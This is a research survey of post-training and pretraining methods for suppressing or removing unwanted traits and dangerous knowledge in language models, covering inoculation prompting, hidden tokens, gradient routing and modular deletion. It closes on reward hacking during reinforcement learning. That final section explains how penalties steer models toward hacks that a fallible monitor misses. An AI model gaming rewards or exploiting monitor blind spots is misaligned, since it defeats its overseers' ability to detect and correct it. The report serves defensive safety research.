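Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, argue that steering, prompting, changing the reward and filtering the data all do the same thing. They start from a standard result about training a model to earn reward while staying close to its original behaviour. The best such model satisfies:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

- π₀(y | x) is the original model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and π*(y | x) is the trained model's.
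- r(x, y) is the reward for the answer.
- β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour.

If the reward combines several independent concepts, it splits into a sum:

log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

Here cᵢ scores how well the answer shows concept i, and K does not depend on the answer. Some concepts, such as flattery, may earn reward only because they happen to accompany good answers. Explaining away a concept means cancelling its term, so the best model no longer has to show it.

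A developer can subtract a probe's score for the concept from the reward, or filter out the examples in which the concept predicts which answer won. Steering and prompting instead raise the probability of answers that show the concept before training starts. The amount that a prompt P explains is:

A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, P) − log π₀(y | x)

Suppose the original model flatters 10% of the time without the inoculation prompt and 80% with it, and 90% of the training answers flatter. Training without the prompt has to raise the log-probability of flattery by log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. The prompt provides log(0.8/0.1), or 2.08, of that increase, so training with the prompt only has to add 0.12. This raises the odds of flattery from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25. If the odds without the prompt rise by the same factor, the finished model flatters 20% of the time once the prompt is removed, compared with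 90% if it had been trained without the prompt.

To test the account, Bhalla's team planted traits such as excessive cheerfulness and a habit of bringing up goblins. In each of two training stages for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they replaced the answers to 5% of the prompts with versions that taught the trait. All four kinds of intervention generally reduced the planted traits. The filter, which worked on individual tokens, was less reliable for broad traits, such as formality, that no particular words express.

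Results were less uniform for unwanted behaviour already present in a widely used training dataset. Preference training on these data made models comply more often with harmful requests. Inoculation prompting brought no consistent improvement, so the team left it out of that comparison. Changing the reward worked most consistently, in models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Steering towards refusal on the preferred answers worked poorly, and that steering direction then had less effect on the finished model. Steering on the rejected answers, to explain why they were rejected, worked better.

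The team also tried to prevent four behaviours that appeared only with certain kinds of prompt, including sycophancy about physics. Even with the best intervention for each, only the invention of web links on sensitive subjects fell by a statistically significant amount. The formula assumes that concepts are independent, but sycophancy about physics is hard to separate from sycophancy in general. The account explains well why such different procedures can have similar effects, but a developer cannot use it to predict which one will work on a given trait.

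### How the trait comes back

In the flattery example, the weight w acted in every context. A real model can also learn to behave differently when the inoculation prompt is present. Suppose a second weight u acts only with the prompt. The strength of flattery is then w + u + 0.9 with the prompt and w without it. Both weights receive the same gradient, and training stops at w = u = 0.05. After training, flattery has strength 0.05 without the prompt and 1 with it.

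If the prompt is irrelevant and supplies none of the trait, w and u each rise to 0.5. The trait then appears at half strength without the prompt, which looks like successful inoculation. A wanted trait would shrink in the same way. Two members of Riché's team had earlier argued that this effect accounts for part of what researchers attribute to inoculation.

The trait may also return under prompts that do not look like triggers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculation with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt left GPT-4.1 misaligned under several benign system prompts. Riché and colleagues brought out suppressed traits with prompts that shared the inoculation prompt's sentence structure or keywords, and even with negations such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". A company that added that sentence to an inoculated chatbot's system prompt as a precaution could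 therefore bring the trait back.

Riché's team ran the same tests on models trained with the basic inoculation adapter and found no such triggers on any of three datasets. The gated versions had some triggers, but they were weaker than those left by prompting. An automated search for harmful conversations on two of the datasets also failed to raise misalignment in the adapter-trained models above the original model's level. The researchers consider this weak evidence because a search can miss a trigger.

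Inoculating against an unwanted trait can also weaken the learning of wanted ones. Dymkiewicz's team found that inoculating against poetic style lowered the score for stating how confident an answer was from 85.2 to 71.3. Wichers and colleagues had earlier found that inoculating against playfulness hindered the learning of empathy. GPT-4.1 learned capital letters less well when Tan and colleagues inoculated it against Spanish, although a Qwen model did not have this problem.

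### Showing the model when not to use the trait

Ordinary inoculation never shows the model a good answer without the bad instruction. Dymkiewicz and colleagues added such examples in a method called stratified inoculation. The developer finds a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait alone, and pairs them with varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait. These prompts include neutral instructions, unrelated statements and negations of the inoculation prompt. All other examples keep the inoculation prompt. In the main experiments, the clean examples made up 5% of the distinct data and were repeated until they made up 25% of the training.

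The table gives scores out of 100. The unwanted trait's score is an average over six kinds of prompt that do not request the trait. For comparison, the fifth column gives the result of training only on clean examples, which took 20 times as many clean examples.

| Unwanted trait | Wanted trait | Unwanted, ordinary inoculation | Unwanted, stratified | Unwanted, clean data only | Wanted, ordinary inoculation | Wanted, stratified |
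|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Self-introduction | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| Capital letters | French | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 52.9 | 71.2 |
| Poetic style | Stating confidence | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 | 67.9 | 81.0 |
| Dangerous sports advice | Historical context | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 76.7 | 83.0 |
| Harmful financial advice | Technical terms | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 | 87.9 | 80.1 |
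| Dangerous medical advice | Advice for different circumstances | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 | 82.9 | 90.2 |

Stratified inoculation reduced the unwanted trait in all six cases and usually preserved more of the wanted one. The exception was the financial model, which lost some technical vocabulary and still gave far more harmful advice than a model trained on clean data.

A developer with a few clean examples could also discard the rest of the data. When Dymkiewicz's team trained only on the clean 5%, the unwanted traits stayed low, but the models learned much less of the wanted traits. They scored 40.0 for historical context, compared with 83.0 for stratified inoculation, and 34.2 for technical terms, compared with 80.1. Repeating the small dataset for longer taught more of the wanted traits but badly damaged the quality of the answers.

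Clean examples should be selected strictly, because putting contaminated answers among them considerably increased the unwanted trait, while leaving clean answers under the inoculation prompt did little harm. The errors in these experiments were random, however, and a real classifier might repeatedly miss the same subtle kind of bad advice.

After stratification, a user can still bring out the trait by asking for it. The French model still scored 90.6 for capital letters when given the original inoculation prompt. Replacing up to half of the bad answers under that prompt with clean ones weakened the effect roughly in proportion to the share replaced. The team also tied the trait to a password, which a company could strip from users' messages. Wrong or altered passwords produced much less of the trait than the correct one.

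### A prompt that nobody can type

Africa and Holmes replace the inoculation prompt with a new token, which works as follows:

1. They add a token to the model's vocabulary and train only the vectors that represent it. The training questions use about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait, and ask, for example, which answer contains more of what the token names.
2. They fine-tune the model with the token as the entire system prompt on bad examples. Clean examples with ordinary prompts make up the other half of the training.
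3. They delete the token's vectors before deployment. The software that splits text into tokens can then never produce it, whatever a user types.

They tested this on Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. After training on dangerous sports advice with stratified inoculation, the Qwen model gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when a user typed the English inoculation prompt or a close variant. With the new token, the rate was 0.1%. Across the informative comparisons on their main tasks, the rates were 12–32% with stratified inoculation and at most 8% with the token. Without any trigger, the unwanted traits appeared about equally often after both methods.

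The token had to be trained before it was used. When it was an untrained copy of the word "thing", users could bring the trait back on Qwen and Gemma by typing "thing". When it was a random vector, users could bring it back on Qwen by typing the letter "z".

In this report's terms, the method suppresses the trait behind a trigger that is hard to find, but does not prevent it from forming. When Africa and Holmes put the token back, the trait returned. They also gave an attacker the model's weights to search for prompts that would bring the trait back. Compared with the same search after stratified inoculation with the same clean data, this search recovered the trait nearly as well on Gemma and about half as well on OLMo, but it failed on Qwen.

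The token also failed in other ways. The OLMo model gave historical context in only 15–49% of its answers on the main tasks, compared with about 50% after stratified inoculation. On a sycophancy task, the Qwen and OLMo models agreed with wrong answers more often than after stratified inoculation, even without a trigger, and keeping the trigger secret does not prevent that.

Africa and Holmes also tested the inoculation adapter on the sports task. It made the English trigger less effective on two of three models but erased the wanted trait, a worse result than Riché and colleagues reported. A gradient-routing method leaked less than the token on nearly all the main tasks but kept less of the wanted trait on Qwen and Gemma.

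### Choosing a procedure

A developer who can only fine-tune through a company's interface will usually have to use prompting, as Tan and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. Prompting requires a description of the trait but no labels for individual examples. If the developer can confidently identify a small number of clean examples, stratification is worth the extra work. The developer should check before training that the original model shows the trait when prompted to, and test the trained model with negated and slightly altered versions of the prompt.

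When developers have access to the weights, the choice of method depends mainly on whether a prompt can elicit the trait. If it can, preventative steering requires neither a fixed phrase in the training data nor an extra adapter. If it cannot, because the trait is a new skill, the model refuses to show it, or the model does not yet follow instructions, the inoculation adapter has the strongest evidence. Training the adapter requires a separate dataset that shows the trait, which for a dangerous capability means collecting dangerous material. Concept ablation is a better candidate when the unwanted feature is a shortcut and the data contain enough information to do the task without it.

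The training stage can rule out some of these choices. Most of the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the answers are fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and Riché and colleagues warn that an inoculation prompt can lead it to explore more unwanted strategies. One remedy they describe is to generate answers under a prompt that discourages the behaviour, then train on them under a prompt that encourages it. For preference training, Bhalla's results favour changing the reward, or filtering tokens when the unwanted behaviour appears in short, recognisable stretches of text.

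The hidden token suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers and has both matched pairs of answers and clean examples. It offers much less protection if the company publishes the weights. Africa and Holmes expect that an attacker with the weights could undo the safeguard directly, and anyone who also obtained the token's vectors, about 20 kilobytes, could add them back to the model.

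## Confining knowledge to removable parameters during pretraining

Penalising a capability can make it harder to detect without removing it. Cloud and colleagues therefore use gradient routing, which lets the capability form but controls where, so that a developer can delete that part of the network after training. The technique leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not reward the model for storing knowledge where a detector will miss it. Other parts of the network may still learn the same material and keep it after the deletion.

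The technique relies on labelled examples. Forget data, such as virology papers, contain knowledge the finished model should lack, and retain data contain knowledge it should keep.

### Blocking a gradient without changing the prediction

Gradient routing changes the chain rule that carries the loss back through the network. For any quantity v that the network computes, the routed derivative is:

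D(v) = Σᵤ α(v, u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v

- D(v) stands in for the ordinary derivative of the loss with respect to v. For the loss itself, it is 1.
- The sum runs over every quantity u that the network computes directly from v.
- α(v, u) is a mask value that the developer chooses for each training example. A value of 1 everywhere gives ordinary training, and a value of 0 blocks the gradient on that link.

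In the bird network, the duck on the lake produces activations of 0.5 and 0.2 and an output of 0.7. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is −0.6. In ordinary training, this reaches both hidden units, so w₁ and w₂ each get a gradient of −0.6. If the developer sets the mask to 0 on the link from a₁ to the output, w₂ still gets −0.6 but w₁ gets 0. The mask doesn't change the forward pass, so the network still uses the feet to make its prediction.

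In code, the developer replaces a layer's activations a with m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a), where m is the mask. stop(a) has the same value as a, but the software sends no gradient back through it. The layer's output is therefore always a, while its gradient is multiplied by m. Cloud's team usually masked only a few layers, used mask values of 0 or 1, and gave every example in a category the same mask.

They first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code, in this case 32 numbers, and rebuilds the image from it. They routed handwritten digits from 0 to 4 to one half of the code and digits from 5 to 9 to the other half, and added a penalty on the code's size. A separate decoder that received only the second half could rebuild 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This split would not arise by itself, because a code learned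 from one group of digits normally works for the other too.

In a language model with 303 million parameters, they routed only the word "California". Wherever it was the next word, they blocked the gradients in layers 6 to 18 along every dimension of the model's main activations except one. After training, the words most closely tied to that dimension included California but also Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. Adding a single number to that dimension made the model write about California.

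### Expand, route, ablate

To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues use three steps:

1. Expand: add randomly initialised neurons to chosen layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch. On chosen tokens in the forget data, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, to zero or even below it. A negative rate makes the original neurons worse at predicting those tokens.
3. Ablate: delete the added neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on retain data to repair the damage.

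They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget data were the 20% of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When some of these stories had no label, the procedure raised the model's loss on woodland stories by more than data filtering did. But the model also got worse at other stories, in proportion to how much data the team routed.

The drawback was more obvious in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The team routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by about 1.7 on biology papers linked to weapons risk and by 1.9 on ordinary web text, so at that point the deletion had broken the model in general. After 32 steps of training on web text to repair the model and a brief attempt to restore the virology, the loss was still 0.18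 higher on the biology papers but only 0.03 higher on web text. The routing had therefore localised some virology, although the deletion alone could not have shown this.

Cloud and colleagues say that results are sensitive to which data a developer routes, which region receives them and the mask values. They also routed each token without regard to its neighbours, which may not work for a capability that depends on context.

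### Absorption

Gradient routing can handle missing labels better than filtering can, because of an effect Cloud's team call absorption. Training on labelled examples first builds features for the forget topic in the designated part of the network. Those features also respond to related unlabelled examples and help to predict them, which reduces the error on those examples, so the other parameters learn less from them.

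Suppose the designated part contributes d to a prediction, the rest of the network contributes g, and the target is 1. Let the loss be half the squared error, ½(1 − d − g)², so the size of the gradient on g equals the remaining error. Before any learning, when d and g are both 0, an unlabelled example produces a gradient of size 1 on g. If training on labelled examples has already raised d to 0.8 while g is still 0, the gradient on g is only 0.2.

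If both parts then learn at the same rate, they split the remaining error, ending at d = 0.9 and g = 0.1. Deleting the designated part leaves a prediction of 0.1, whereas a model trained on filtered data would have learned to predict 1 if the filter had missed the same example. If the designated part had started at 0, each part would have ended at 0.5, so the labelled examples need to train the designated part early.

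The designated part also has to be active when the model processes an unlabelled example. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an older design that gives each kind of data its own expert module and runs only one expert at a time. DEMix sent unlabelled woodland stories to the general expert, which learned them without the other expert running. Switching to the general expert made the model better at woodland stories unless every woodland story had a label.

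Some evidence suggests that absorption extends beyond the routed words. When Cloud's team excluded the 20 virology tokens from their measurement, the lasting rise in loss on biology papers was 0.171, compared with 0.182 when the tokens were included. But absorption should weaken as the unlabelled examples become less like the labelled ones. For example, if a keyword list catches virology papers but misses laboratory protocols, the designated part might predict only 0.1 of the target on a protocol. The other parameters would then receive a gradient of 0.9 and learn most of the target.

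### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version of gradient routing that leaks less and costs less. Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a block of neurons. The researchers designate a few of each, in every layer, for the forget topic. In their main experiments this was 1 of 32 heads and 64 of either 2,048 or 4,096 neurons. They sort the training data into three classes:

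| Training data | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget data | The whole network runs | Only the designated ones |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | The whole network runs | All |
| Confidently labelled as retain data | Designated parameters set to zero | Only the others |

The third class prepares the model for the deletion, because it has to predict ordinary text without the designated parameters.

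The method also differs from the earlier version, which blocks gradients at the activations. In the bird network, blocking the link from a₁ stops w₁ from learning, but v₁ still gets its usual gradient of −0.3 because v₁ acts on the activation after the block. A forget example therefore still changes v₁, an outgoing weight that the developer intends to keep. Selective Gradient Masking computes all the gradients normally, then sets those for w₁ and v₁ to zero before the update.

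Blocking activations also distorts what earlier layers learn. Suppose an earlier weight u, equal to 1, multiplies both inputs. Its true gradient is −0.6 × (0.5 + 0.2) = −0.42, but with the link from a₁ blocked it is −0.6 × 0.2 = −0.12. If u is one of the designated parameters, masking parameter gradients instead gives it the full −0.42.

Shilov's team first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on 1.2 billion tokens of English children's stories and their Spanish translations. When 1% of the Spanish had no label, their method removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter and better than a filter that missed the same 1%. The resulting model's English was about as good as the imperfectly filtered model's was 80% of the way through training.

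The researchers also varied how much Spanish the labels missed and how much English they wrongly marked as Spanish. Across most of the range, the method removed more Spanish than filtering did, except when the labels caught every Spanish story, and its advantage was largest when they caught 40–80%. The model's English was usually worse than with filtering. In both this sweep and the woodland experiment, the researchers chose the mislabelled stories at random, which suits absorption because the labelled and unlabelled stories are alike.

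To look for absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly individual examples would update each part of a trained model if nothing were masked. Spanish text mainly updated the designated parameters, as the theory predicts, but the other parameters received updates of similar size from Spanish and English. The size of the updates alone therefore doesn't explain why so little knowledge of Spanish reached those other parameters, and Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates also matters.

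### How much the unlabelled data taught

Leakage measures how much the remaining parameters learned from forget data that the labels missed. To calculate it, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and plotted the loss on Spanish against the number of Spanish training tokens. They then measured the Spanish loss of a model trained with their method, after the deletion, and used the curve to find how many Spanish tokens would produce the same loss in ordinary training.

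In one run, 20% of the Spanish had no label, which came to 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because an ordinary model learns fully from whatever the filter misses. To match this result, a filter would have to catch 99.87% of the 718 million Spanish tokens, missing at most 965,000. The labels in this run caught 80%.

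At this model size, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish data unlabeled. Leakage also fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This trend is encouraging, but a 64-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards.

The leakage figures may also be too low. Deleting parameters can make a model assign unrealistically small probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the model still has the knowledge. Shilov's team corrected for this in their other experiments by training one adjustment per vocabulary item before measuring the loss, but they left the correction out of the leakage calculation to simplify the comparison between model sizes.

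### What it cost to remove biology

In the more realistic experiment, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier labeled the articles, and those it labeled as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. Many other articles contain some biology, so the labels had natural errors. The researchers compared their method with a narrow filter that removed only the biology articles and a broad filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

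They expressed each result as a compute penalty, which is how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

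The paper reports the penalty on general subjects as 5% in some places and 6% in others, but either figure understates what a developer gives up by choosing this method over filtering. The filtered models trained for the same number of steps as the ordinary model, with more general text in place of the removed biology, and ended up ahead of it. On general subjects, the model trained with the narrow filter was equivalent to 110% of the ordinary training run and the masked model to 95%, which puts the masked model about 14% behind the filtered one.

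Shilov's team emphasise that their method removed more biology than either filter at any given level of general performance. This held throughout training, but a developer has to release one model, and the narrow filter's final model looks attractive. It kept far more medicine and chemistry than the masked model, although an ordinary model would need 5% of the usual computation to match its knowledge of biology, compared with 1% to match the masked model's. The researchers respond that larger models learn more from each example, so the few documents that slip past a filter could matter more in a frontier model, but their experiment was too small to test this.

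The original form of gradient routing did much worse on this task, ending with about the same losses that the narrow filter's model had reached only 20% of the way through training. Masking parameter gradients therefore removed most of the performance penalty that had made localisation look impractical.

Two checks make the removal more convincing. The loss rose across biology words generally, so a few extreme errors don't explain the higher average. The same pattern appeared when the researchers used military history and warfare as the forget topic.

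Selective Gradient Masking could in principle yield two models from one run, a complete one for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else. In the main configuration, however, the complete model was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85% before deletion, because only a small set of parameters could learn from biology articles and they did so inefficiently. A looser configuration designated more neurons for biology and let biology text update the word embeddings and some outgoing weights. This cut the penalty before deletion to 30%, while the penalty after deletion was still 88%. A developer who wants the removable parameters to be useful therefore has to accept that some of the knowledge will be stored in other parameters.

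### Several models from one training run

Roland and colleagues designed Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, or GRAM, for developers who want both kinds of model. They keep the full block of neurons in each layer, called the core, and add a small module for each sensitive subject. The output of the combined layer is:

h_out = E₀(h) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h)

Here h is the layer's input, E₀ is the core and Eᵢ is the module for subject i. The switch mᵢ is 1 when that module is on and 0 when it is off. Labels on the training data determine the switch values, so the network does not learn where to send each token.

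When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module both run. Training always updates the module but updates the core and the other shared weights only some of the time. When the model trains on general text, the core runs and is updated. In a fraction of these batches, a randomly chosen module is also active, so that the core learns to work with modules on or off.

Both frequencies matter. The team varied them in the small model trained on children's stories, which had a separate module for each of four story topics. The table shows the effect of the first frequency, measured as before by how far into its training an ordinary model reached the same level.

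| How often shared weights learned from the four topics | General stories | Topics switched on | Topics switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 88% | 69% |
| Always | 97% | 104% | 89% |

Letting the shared weights learn from the special topics improved the model's performance on everything, including the topics the developer wanted to remove. The second frequency, how often a module joins in on general stories, has a different trade-off. When no module joined in, the model scored 98% on general stories with every module off but only 87% with one on. When a module always joined in, the core came to depend on the modules, and switching them all off reduced the score to 79%. Between these extremes, the model scored about 93% with all modules off or one on. Roland's team recommend moderate values for both frequencies.

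The realistic test used an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers. The training data also included about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core.

They compared five configurations of this model, the core alone and the core with each module in turn, with five separately filtered models. On average, the configurations performed about as well as the filtered models on general text, the subjects they kept and the subjects they lacked. Training the filtered models took five times as much computation. With the virology module on, the model scored about 98% on virology. They could also give partial access by multiplying the module's output by a number between 0 and 1,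 without affecting general performance.

Switching four modules on or off independently gives 16 configurations. With all four on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained in that configuration. In the stories experiment, general performance stayed at about 88% when the number of removable topics increased from 4 to 20. The removed topics were somewhat less well isolated with 20 modules because each module had less data to learn from.

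### When LoRA does as well

A simpler design also produces several models with about the compute needed to train one. The developer trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a separate LoRA adapter for each sensitive subject. If all the sensitive text is labeled, the frozen model is never trained on it, so no routing is needed. In the 800-million-parameter test, this design matched both GRAM and filtering.

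GRAM did better in two situations. The first was combining subjects. Switching on all four LoRA adapters together reduced performance on every subject, while GRAM's modules combined without loss. Roland and colleagues do not know why. The methods' overall results differed because of when the added parts were trained, alongside the core or afterwards. The parts' shape mattered little, since building GRAM from LoRA adapters, or replacing the adapters with small blocks of neurons, made little difference. The comparison may also favor LoRA, because each subject had little data and adapters can run out of capacity with more data.

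To test the second situation, missing labels, the team removed the labels from half the data and trained 400-million-parameter models. For filtering and LoRA, they treated unlabelled text as general text. For GRAM, they ran and updated the core and every module on this text, which let the relevant module absorb the material without anyone having to identify that module.

| Method, with half the labels missing | General text | Removed subjects |
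|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 96% | 60% |
| Filtering | 99% | 85% |
| LoRA | Not far from the baseline | 85% |

Lower scores are better in the last column. With filtering, the model learned the sensitive subjects about as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through training. With GRAM, it learned them only as well as an ordinary model does about 60% of the way through, but it lost about three points on general text.

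This is the strongest argument for routing over filtering, but it depends on adjusted model sizes and random label errors. Roland's team had to shrink the core slightly and make the modules an eighth of their usual size before GRAM worked well here, so a developer can't assume that settings carry over from fully labelled data. They also list non-random label errors as an open problem. A real classifier is likely to consistently miss the same kinds of document, such as protocols in an unusual format, and a module that has never trained on such documents may not absorb them.

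### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models at seven sizes, with 1% as much sensitive text as general text. GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size. With the modules off, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. The team suspect that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which also help with virology, while large models also learn facts that appear only in virology papers.

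Roland and colleagues point out that even after the deletion, larger models were still better in absolute terms than smaller ones at the subjects meant to be removed, such as virology. A developer who wants to keep a model's knowledge below a fixed danger level needs to measure that knowledge in absolute terms, because a frontier model could know much less than it would have without the deletion and still know too much. The study also included only one training run at each of the two largest sizes, 2 billion and 5 billion parameters.

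The 5-billion-parameter model was unexpectedly good at virology with its module on, because of how the team handled a problem that anyone implementing the method could run into. Developers often imitate a large batch by adding up the gradients from several small batches before making an update. If one small batch is virology and the next is general text, gradients from the general text can get into the virology module's total and dilute what it learns. At smaller sizes, the team had compensated by showing the model each sensitive text three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters, they kept the gradients separate but did not reduce the repetition.

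In a 200-million-parameter model, separating the gradients raised performance on the kept subject from 75% to 111% and on general text from 94% to 99%, while the removed subjects stayed at about 70%. To separate them, the team used a detached copy of a module's weights whenever that module should not learn from a small batch. The detached copy gives the same output but collects no gradient.

### Letting facts settle without masking gradients

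A concurrent method localises knowledge much more finely and does not mask gradients. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) divide the neurons in each layer into a shared backbone, which always runs, and a pool of "sinks". Each source of training data gets its own random selection of sinks. When the model trains on a document, the backbone and that source's sinks run, and both learn in the ordinary way. To remove the source, the developer disables its sinks.

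The main experiment used about 6 million Wikipedia articles as sources, each of which activated 100 of 8,000 sink neurons. Each sink neuron was therefore active for about one article in 80, while backbone neurons were active for all of them. Both receive the same signal to learn a fact that appears in only one article, but training on other articles keeps overwriting it in the backbone. The sinks therefore learn the fact first, which reduces the error and leaves little signal for the backbone to learn it. This resembles absorption, except that the sinks learn first because of reduced interference rather than labels and masks.

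In a 1-billion-parameter model, disabling an article's sinks removed most facts found only in that article but kept facts that also appeared in other articles. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. The retrained model also reproduced some facts found only in the removed article, presumably because it could infer them from other articles. The method did not measurably reduce performance on four standard benchmarks, where the model averaged 56.0% and an ordinary one 55.5%.

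Keeping facts that sources share is right for a copyright or privacy request, but it is a problem for dangerous knowledge. If each virology paper is its own source, the backbone will learn a technique that appears in hundreds of papers, and disabling sinks won't remove it. To make it removable, the developer would have to define all of virology as one source before training. Ghosal and colleagues tested this kind of grouping by treating the seven Harry Potter books as one source. With that source's sinks disabled, the model predicted the books no better than a model that had never trained on them. Removal requests that don't match a predefined source remain an open problem.

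### From a pretrained model to a product

After pretraining, companies train a model to follow instructions and hold conversations. Roland's team did not do this with GRAM, and they warn that it could strengthen or weaken the separation. It isn't obvious which modules should be on during this training. If they are all on, the core might come to depend on them, as it did in the stories experiment. If they are off, the core might change so that they no longer work well with it when a vetted user needs them.

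Later work applies localisation to other architectures and targets. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) studies moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends gradient routing from knowledge to dispositions.

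Better masks will not solve the problem of knowledge that has both wanted and unwanted uses. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing could handle such knowledge more efficiently than filtering, by isolating a narrow dangerous part while the model still learns general biology. They accept that removing one capability may unavoidably harm another that relies on the same internal mechanisms. The 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment shows how large that harm can be even when the labels cover only biology. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applied Selective Gradient Masking for different fractions of training to produce models with varying overlap between two subjects. It reports that removing one subject after training damaged the other more when the two overlapped more.

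Deleting a module also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. Shilov's team expect their models to use dangerous material that a user puts in the prompt, as filtered models do. A reader of the forum version of the GRAM post asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models can learn continually and work out the missing knowledge for themselves. The GRAM experiments don't settle this question, because they measured only how well models of up to 5 billion parameters predict text. In July 2026, Anthropic was not sure it would ever apply the method to its production models.

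## Confining reward hacking to a removable adapter during reinforcement learning

Developers can also use localisation against a disposition, such as reward hacking. The pretraining experiments used a fixed set of texts, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data, so a hack that earns a high reward appears more often in the next batch. Developers can't label these attempts in advance, so they rely on a monitor, a fallible classifier, rule or model that flags unwanted behaviour.

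Repairing the model after the deletion is also harder. Cloud and colleagues point out that retraining a model to repair the loss of a capability could change its disposition again. The remaining network therefore has to work immediately, including in situations that the deleted part used to handle.

### How a penalty favours the hacks a monitor misses

Lowering the reward of every attempt that a monitor flags can go wrong. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, by Ward, Hu and colleagues, shows how with a toy task in which a model answers questions about the colours of objects and earns 1 point for a right answer. The faulty reward adds 0.1 for each different filler word from a list of four: "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor flags the last three but misses "indeed".

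The researchers trained the model with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The table shows the advantages of four answers, with and without a 2-point penalty for flagged answers.

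| Answer | Reward | Monitor | Advantage, no penalty | Advantage, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | Not flagged | +0.42 | +0.92 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Flagged | +0.65 | −0.57 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | Not flagged | +0.65 | +1.00 |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Flagged | −1.72 | −1.35 |

The two hacks are equally attractive until the penalty makes "indeed" the best answer in the group. "Indeed" stays 0.1 ahead of the honest answer however large the penalty is. In the experiment, the model trained with the penalty consistently used "indeed". Baum (2026) argues more generally in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can favour breaking a rule undetected if breaking it earns more on average than keeping it, even after penalties.

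Penalties can limit reward hacking when the monitor catches it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) penalised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whenever they detected hacking. The penalty kept hacking below 20% of attempts, and the model continued to improve at the real task.

The pattern of a monitor's errors seems to matter more than their number. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model ten times under each condition. Penalties based on probes or language-model judges mostly failed to stop it from hacking. Simulated monitors that made random errors prevented hacking as well or better, even when they were less accurate. If a monitor consistently misses certain hacks, the model can learn to use them, as it can learn any other regularity in the reward,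 but random errors have no pattern to learn.

### Letting the monitor choose which parameters learn

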